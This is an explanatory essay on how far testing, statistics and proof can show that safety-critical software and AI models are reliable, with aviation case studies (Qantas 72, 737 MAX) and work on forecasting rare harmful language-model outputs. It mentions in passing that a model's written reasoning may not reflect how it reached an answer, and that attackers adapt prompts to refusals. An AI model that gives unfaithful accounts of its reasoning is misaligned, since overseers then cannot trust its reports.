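Even a perfect test score supports only a limited claim about the error rate. A language model that answers all 1,000 questions in a benchmark correctly could still have an error rate of up to 0.3%. It takes about 30,000 trials without an error to show a rate of at most one in 10,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years on a single unit or 34 years on 10,000 units.

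The 95% is the test's minimum chance of rejecting a system that is worse than the limit, not the chance that a passing system meets it. If a hundred manufacturers each submit a system slightly worse than the limit, nearly five will pass on average, even though none meets the limit.

Even a good system can fail the test. If the claim is one error in 10,000, a system with half that error rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. At one error in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Testers can decide in advance to allow one error, which makes a good system more likely to pass, but they then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

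### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

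Measuring the rate precisely, or showing that the cars are safer than people, takes much longer.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
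| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of success. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer than people, they would have to drive 215 billion miles, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

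Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the table, but 275 million is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, which is largely why Waymo's record can already show an improvement in injuries but not in deaths.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three is valid only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same and the tester notices every failure.

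Small differences between testing and use can matter a great deal. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records leave out maintenance sessions because they are not normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends the same combination, the software will fail each time, even though the customer's inputs match the records in every other way.

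Software can also depend on something that nobody thought to record. In another of their examples, a developer who had deliberately avoided using GPS signals assured assessors that a program did not rely on them. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Trials that look separate may not be independent. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each in ten wordings. If a model that gets one wording right nearly always gets the other nine right, the 1,000 answers provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

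*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) discusses a firm that wants to run a critical function on an existing operating system. The firm has records of about 100 million hours without a failure. That would be more than enough to show a rate below one in ten million hours if each hour were an independent trial, but an operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started. A whole run from start-up to shutdown might count as one trial, but hardly any two runs have exactly the same inputs, and the firm has no way to show that future runs will resemble past ones. The problem is smaller for devices that return to the same starting state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do.

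Repairs and updates also weaken the evidence, because a bad fix can make a program much less reliable than before. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends the cautious approach of treating a repaired program as new and restarting the count. Under this rule, a company that updates its software every month never has more than a month of evidence about the current version.

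Missed failures make a system look better than it is. If a tester notices only half of all failures, then n trials with no noticed failures give an upper limit of 6/n on the error rate instead of 3/n.

### Why nobody can measure one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known case against measuring the reliability of such software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would come after about 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

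Using past bug fixes to predict a program's reliability can still require impractically long testing. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rate as engineers fix bugs, then extends it to later fixes. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

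Testing on real projects has the same diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running.

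Faster testing helps only if a system receives inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. They also didn't think engineers could avoid the problem by combining several versions of a program, since nobody could show that the versions fail independently. They concluded that the industry had to either accept less demanding requirements or give up measuring whether software met them. Aviation has in effect done the second by using development assurance.

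Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with the evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should believe that

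chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million.

An assessor who already strongly believes a program is reliable can justify more confidence after testing, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who wants to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

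A good record with similar projects cannot easily justify such a strong opinion. If a company's development method has succeeded on all n of its projects, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the ten successes.

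Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that people drew opposite lessons from this work. Some engineers rejected probabilities for software altogether, while others cited it to defend approving software without any measurement. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They think regulators and the public should know when nobody can justify confidence in a system's failure rate before it enters service. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

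### Safety integrity levels

Testing can sometimes show that a system meets less demanding requirements. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard sets separate failure limits for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and for functions that work continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood calculated how much failure-free operation it would take to show that a function meets each limit.

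For functions that act on demand:

| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Clean demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

For functions that work continuously:

| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Clean hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Years on one unit, for 95% |
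|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

People sometimes quote a level's failure rate without saying whether it is per demand or per hour, which can make it wrong by a factor of 10,000. The two scales roughly agree for a function that has to act about once a year, since failing on one demand in 10,000 then means failing about once in 88 million hours. But they require very different amounts of testing. If a simulated emergency takes a minute, a tester can run 30,000 of them in three weeks, while 300 million hours of continuous operation is infeasible for most products.

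The limits apply to the complete safety function, including its hardware. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for the software alone. The standard recommends stricter development methods at higher levels, as in aviation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

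The Sizewell B nuclear power station shows how a regulator can respond when the evidence falls short. Its main software-based shutdown system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the system was tested intensively, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported only one failure in 1,000. A reassessment of the plant's safety found that this rate was enough. After the plant was licensed, researchers ran a statistical test large enough to check the original requirement.

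### Adding other evidence

An expert who has examined a program may be fairly sure that it is reliable without being able to say how likely every possible failure rate is. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how to draw cautious conclusions from such partial beliefs. Their approach led to conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only what the expert is willing to state and assumes the worst about everything else.

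Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so before any tests the chance of failure on the next demand could be about 10%. A few tests without a failure rule out that case. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 7,000 in the worst remaining case. Someone with no opinion beforehand would put it at about 1 in 1,000, and would need roughly 6,000 more failure-free demands to reach the expert's figure.

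The result depends heavily on the expert's confidence in the original claim. If that confidence is 50% instead of 90%, the chance of failure after the same test could be as high as 1 in 2,600. Passing the tests cannot raise that confidence much, because a system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands would almost certainly pass them too. The expert therefore has to justify the 90% some other way, which may be difficult for someone who has seen few similar systems in service.

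Littlewood describes another way to combine evidence when a complicated main system has a simple backup. If the backup has no faults at all, the two can never fail together. If it has a fault, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever the main system does. Then:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the backup has a fault

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. Showing this directly by testing would take three million demands without a failure. The calculation assumes that a fault in the backup is no more likely if the main system fails, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently. But someone must still show that the backup has a 99% chance of being free of faults.

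### When testing is practical

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers give up too easily on measuring software's reliability. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, points out that for many small programs, a computer can run millions of tests. It takes 4.61 million tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million uses.

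A computer can sometimes test every possible input to a program. Ashmore's team built a test system that checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At that speed, 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. But adding one more number of the same size would lengthen the test to about 39 days, and adding two would lengthen it to 27 years.

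Even a rough estimate can help engineers decide what to improve. In a simplified version of Ashmore's example, an accident happens if a mechanical part fails, or if both a program and its mechanical backup fail. The part fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. If engineers assume that the program almost never fails, they will concentrate on the part. But if the best rate they can justify for the program is one failure in 100 uses, the program and backup together are the greater danger, because both will fail once in 10,000 uses, assuming their failures are independent.

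Ashmore accepts that the method does not suit every program. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours, instead of a million uses, would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible. Mass testing also needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made long tests easier, but warn that doubts about the test equipment and the answer checker then matter more than the number of tests.

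### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may give a dangerous answer to a prompt only once in 10,000 tries. A test that records only whether each answer was safe will probably miss that answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer. For many behaviours, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

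They then used the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. Each prompt has some probability of producing a dangerous answer, and Q(n) is the level of that probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n reduces it by about the same proportion.

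Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing a dangerous answer, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced none.

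Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning but far too imprecise to show that a system meets a strict limit. Across their tests of the most dangerous prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

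The forecasts assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that users do not adapt their requests to the model's answers. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption. Researchers must also choose which behaviour to look for, so the method cannot forecast one that nobody has imagined.

### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Until recently, it took experts years of work, and few projects could afford it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

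The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the project's test programs will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

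Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. A computer can check every step, so nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do need to read the statement that Claude proved and decide whether it is the one they care about. A library that opens the wrong medical image without crashing would satisfy these proofs. Similarly, a proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the specification was flawed.

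A proof also depends on its description of the world outside the program. Anthropic's proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not automatically apply to a phone or laptop with a different kind of processor, because it runs a different compiled program. They also do not cover a chip that overheats or departs from its published design.

Finally, the proof or the software that checks it could contain a mistake. Littlewood notes that a faulty proof would not show how often the program fails. A good proof checker makes such mistakes much less likely, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody kept records of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, engineers find it hard to convert a proof into a probability for a fault tree.

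Proofs work best when people can define success exactly. "Does not crash" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a pedestrian in a camera image or of good medical advice. For a system that recognises pedestrians or gives medical advice, engineers can prove that the surrounding software limits the system's actions, but they still have to test its judgements, and the rule of three applies to those tests.

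## Why an unforeseen failure can do more harm than a foreseen one

Two systems that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Much depends on whether a safeguard stops a failure before it hurts someone, and engineers can usually build safeguards only for failures they have thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual steps in safety engineering for a critical system such as an autopilot. Engineers first list the hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements to eliminate or reduce each one. They check that the requirements cover the whole list, then build the system and verify that it meets them. The list grows as they work. If they add a fire suppression system to protect the electronics, for instance, they must also consider what happens if that system fails. Finally, they write the safety case.

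Most of what protects people during a failure depends on someone having foreseen it. Engineers fit alarms for conditions they expect and backups for parts they expect to break. Airlines write checklists for the same conditions and train pilots to use them. A failure that nobody foresaw may set off no alarm, or a misleading one, and the crew will have no checklist for it. Verification doesn't help, because it compares the system with requirements that omit the same failure.

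The operator then has to work out what to do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator becomes.

### The same failure rate, 14 times the harm

In this invented example, two systems each fail 100 times in a million uses. Engineers planned for 95% of system A's failures but only 5% of system B's. Alarms, backups and trained operators contain 99% of the failures that engineers planned for, so only 1% do harm. People contain half of the failures that engineers didn't plan for.

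| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures planned for | 95 | 5 |
| Of these, uncontained (1%) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Failures not planned for | 5 | 95 |
| Of these, uncontained (50%) | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| All uncontained failures | 3.45 | 47.55 |

If uncontained failures are equally serious in both systems, B does about 14 times as much harm as A. To be as safe as A, B would have to fail only about once in 138,000 uses.

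Even in system A, the five failures that nobody planned for cause 72% of the harm. Better alarms that contained 99.9% of the planned-for failures would reduce A's uncontained failures from 3.45 to about 2.6. Planning for 99% of all A's failures instead would reduce them to about 1.5. So once the defences work well, looking for missing hazards can be more useful than improving the defences further.

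The difference in harm between systems A and B depends on how well people contain failures they had no plan for. If they contained 90% of these failures, B would do 6.6 times as much harm as A, but if they contained 99%, the two would be equally safe. The argument therefore needs evidence that people cope worse with failures nobody planned for.

### Automation surprises

Some of that evidence comes from research on pilots. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses its title term for situations in which a crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998) summarised their findings from surveys, incident reports and flight simulators in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*.

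A surprise often begins when the automation changes mode without the crew noticing. The change may follow from something a pilot entered earlier, a sensor reading or the system's internal logic. The crew then misjudges what the aircraft will do next. Pilots usually discover the mistake from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover.

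Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works in that situation, and the displays show little of what it is doing. Pilots described asking, "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Training can help, but managers told Woods and Sarter that learning the systems took more time than airlines had. Airlines taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

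The more unusual or urgent a situation becomes, the more information the crew has to find and share. A complicated interface adds work when the crew has the least time for it.

Most automation surprises do no harm, which Woods and Sarter attribute to pilots' skill and to the fact that an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. They give no figure for how often crews recover, so their work supports the mechanism but not the 50% in the example above. Their evidence is from the 1990s, but Barshi, writing more recently about the same research, says people still struggle to take over from automation in time.

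### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. These units measure the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received warnings both that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast.

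Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back immediately, but the controls took about two seconds to respond. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

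Airbus had designed the computers to lower the nose if the angle of attack became dangerously high. They normally averaged two units' readings and checked both against the third. If one of the two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. This method coped with single false readings, lasting errors and almost every other pattern. On flight 72, however, a second false reading, of 50.6 degrees, was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. Its average with the other unit's reading was 26 degrees, and the computers lowered the nose as if that angle were real.

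Airbus's safety assessment had listed the failure condition, in which a false high reading makes the computers lower the nose, but had missed this way it could happen. The company told the ATSB that it had assumed the method could handle any problem in a single unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the safety assessment. Neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen repeated false readings of this kind before. Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting a different problem found in flight tests.

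The pilots could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the faulty unit's air data. But the unit's self-tests did not detect the fault in that data, so the pilots got no message to switch it off, and no procedure covered the situation. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to work out what to do in two minutes.

The same fault is known to have occurred on two other flights. In September 2006, the crew of the same aircraft noticed an intermittent fault light and switched the unit off after about 30 minutes. In December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 followed a new procedure that Airbus had issued after the accident, and switched off the air data after 28 seconds. Neither aircraft dived. The December flight might have been fine without the procedure, since the 2006 flight was unharmed by half an hour of false readings. But even before anyone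 had changed the software, the procedure greatly reduced the time in which a dive could happen.

Some defences worked on flight 72 even though nobody had planned for this fault. People wearing seat belts, which protect against a dive whatever its cause, were much less likely to be hurt. After the second dive, the flight control system switched to a mode that lacked one of the two functions that had lowered the nose. General defences like these are one reason to expect people to contain some failures they didn't plan for.

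The design appeared to meet its numerical limit. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic because the dive was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft or kill many people. The limit for hazardous effects is one event in ten million flight hours, and there had been one such event in 28 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the design met the limit would take about 47 million hours with no more than one event. Although the observed rate was below the limit, the ATSB considered the flaw a significant threat to the people on board, and Airbus redesigned the software.

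### The Boeing 737 MAX

Whereas Airbus had missed a way for a failure to happen, Boeing considered the failure that later brought down two 737 MAX aircraft but misjudged how pilots would respond. One faulty sensor could make the MCAS function move the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, and push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the risk.

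Boeing had listed unintended activation of MCAS as a hazard and classed it as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement and immediately counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The guidance also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

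When pilots tested the hazard in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. A real sensor fault would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore left out much of what would confuse a crew.

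The classification also affected the design, because the FAA's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions. It did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor for a function whose failure the company had classed as major. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the likelihood of losing control of the aircraft had not been adequately considered in the design and certification of MCAS (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019).

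Crews faced the failure on three flights. On one of them, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

He told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts. But according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the logs did not properly record what had happened, and the next day's crew did not know that the stabiliser had been moving on its own. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

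In November 2018, the FAA ordered that the flight manual be changed to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and to include instructions to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar failure just after take-off. The crew discussed switching off the motor and apparently did so, but the aircraft was still so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

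Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots would almost always contain the failure, but only one of the three crews did. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but the NTSB found that even the crew who landed safely had not responded as Boeing assumed.

The Ethiopian crash also suggests that a written procedure is not enough. The Qantas crew of December 2008 could follow their procedure while the aircraft cruised normally, but the Ethiopian crew were close to the ground and struggling with the controls. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

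Surprise was only one cause of these crashes. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors to the first crash. The sensor on that aircraft was 21 degrees out of calibration, and the investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and its pilots. But faulty maintenance and imperfect pilots are foreseeable too, and an assessment that assumes a prompt, correct response leaves little margin for them.

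### Surprising to whom?

How surprising a failure is depends on what the observer knows. The second Lion Air crew faced a fault that another crew had dealt with the day before, and a fuller note in the log would have made the aircraft's behaviour less surprising. Similarly, an engineer who knew both the software and the false readings could have predicted the dive on Qantas 72.

Dekker and Woods describe a related problem in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Automation may act correctly for the situation in its model of the world when the real situation is different. Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents and argues that the consequences of misbehaviour grow as people give more authority to more capable software.

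Surprise depends on the observer, so nobody can measure it by examining a machine alone. A regulator who wants predictable behaviour has to specify who must be able to predict it, in how much detail and how far ahead. Designers need to foresee a failure early enough to add a defence. Pilots need to know what the automation is set to do and how to stop it, but they don't need to predict every movement of the tail.

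Prediction also does no good unless someone acts on it. Drunk driving is predictable, yet it still kills people. In the example of the two systems, system A is safer because its defences contain 99% of failures instead of 50%. If engineers foresaw every failure but added no defences, system A would be no safer than system B.

### Surprises that help

A better decision can be surprising too. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first thought was a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. A rule allowing only moves that experts expect would have prohibited that move.

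People also do useful things that no procedure describes. *The ironies of human factors* argues that this variability is indispensable, and that few common measures for helping people work safely would succeed without it. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and airlines had developed their own ways to work around clumsy automation. If a company allowed only behaviour that its designers had foreseen, it would prevent some of these useful actions as well as mistakes.

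Avoiding surprises can also mean giving up useful functions. Woods and Sarter report that some airlines restricted parts of their automation or did not use them at all. On Qantas 72, the crew flew the rest of the way without an autopilot because they had lost trust in the aircraft's systems. The fault would not have affected the second autopilot, and using it would have reduced the captain's workload. The ATSB nevertheless found the crew's choice understandable, partly because the captain could react more quickly to another dive while flying by hand.

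Suppose a program recommends treatments for 1,000 patients and departs from usual practice for 50 of them, with 40 improvements and ten mistakes. A hospital that blocks all 50 departures loses the 40 improvements to avoid the ten mistakes, which is worthwhile only if the average mistake does more than four times as much harm as the average improvement does good.

Checking can give the hospital most of the benefit at less risk. If a specialist reviews the 50 departures, approves 36 of the improvements and stops eight of the mistakes, the hospital gets 36 improvements and two mistakes. It then benefits overall as long as a mistake does less than 18 times as much harm as an improvement does good.

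The usual reply to the argument that surprises can be useful is that people should be able to check a benefit before they rely on it. The reply is strong because a brilliant recommendation and a dangerous one may look the same until someone checks. They don't need to know how the program reached its answer to check it. If a program finds an unexpected way to schedule aircraft maintenance, engineers can still confirm that no aircraft misses an inspection.

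But the specialist in the example also rejected four improvements. When a program is better than its checker at some task, the checker may reject many of its best recommendations because they cannot tell that those recommendations are good.

### When nobody can check first

Sometimes there is no time for a person to check a machine's action before it happens. If the computers on Qantas 72 had needed the captain's approval before lowering the nose, the aircraft would not have dived. But in a real stall, the same rule could waste seconds the crew needed to recover.

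For a function that must act immediately, engineers have to do the checking in advance. The ATSB thought Airbus could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how every type of input affected the software in each mode, especially when it changed modes. It recommended this approach for safety-critical functions where feasible, but acknowledged that it would be hard to apply to a whole complex system.

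Insisting on a check can also do harm if the familiar option is worse. Suppose the standard treatment for a serious illness fails in 40% of patients. Doctors think there is a 75% chance that a new treatment fails in only 20%, and a 25% chance that it fails in 60%. Its expected failure rate is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

A patient who must choose today would do better to take the new treatment, even though nobody can yet check which failure rate is right. A health service that expects to treat thousands of patients has more reason to run a trial first, because later patients would benefit from the result.

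The patient's choice depends on how likely the doctors think each failure rate is. If the two rates were equally likely, the new treatment's expected failure rate would also be 40%, and it would have no advantage. Doctors may be able to base such estimates on earlier patients or similar drugs. But when a machine does something nobody anticipated, there may be no comparable cases from which to estimate the risk.

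## Why learned systems behave in unforeseen ways

A flaw in a human-written rule caused the dive on Qantas 72, but a trained AI model contains no such rules.

A learned model is a large calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A big language model has billions of them. Engineers train the model with a program that compares its output on an example with the desired output, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The program repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the examples, the form of the calculation and the way to measure error. They don't specify what the model should do with each input, so they can't trace a particular response to a requirement.

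Much of what aviation relies on to assure software does not work for learned systems. Under DO-178, developers must trace code to requirements, but nobody can trace a single parameter of a learned model to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is also of little use. A typical model runs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so one test can exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the model will respond to the next input.

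Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, contrast today's models with older expert systems, whose rules people could read. Even when a language model's answer is right, the reasoning it writes out may be unsound or may not reflect how it reached that answer. Pan and colleagues also warn that test results may stop being valid when someone changes the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or the tools it uses.

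### Unfamiliar inputs and accidental cues

A model can match every training example and still be wrong on other inputs, because many different calculations fit the same examples. For instance, the formulas y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both give 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2. When x is 3, they give 3 and 9, and when x is 10, they give 10 and 730. Someone who had seen only the first three points could not tell which formula was right. A photograph consists of millions of numbers instead of one, so a set of example photographs leaves far more of the calculation undecided.

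The National Academies describe a racing drone whose control software had learned by trial and error. The drone beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it when the track changed slightly. Similarly, some medical models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner were less accurate on images from another.

A learned system may give no sign that its output is wrong. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs will label a toaster as one or the other unless its designers have provided another option. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking.

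A model may also learn a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training examples, a failure that Pan and colleagues list as shortcut learning. Suppose a hospital provides 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a label on the image. The label appears on 450 of the 500 pneumonia images and 50 of the others. A model that used only the label would be right 90% of the time. At a second hospital with the same share of pneumonia patients, where the label had nothing to do with illness, it would be right half the time.

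Testing the model on more images from the first hospital would not expose the problem, because the label would predict the diagnosis just as well there. The National Academies report that systems for diagnosing pneumonia did poorly on data from other hospitals. Shortcuts would have this effect, but so would differences in patients or equipment, so poor results elsewhere don't prove that a model has learned the wrong cue.

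### Changes in wording and between runs

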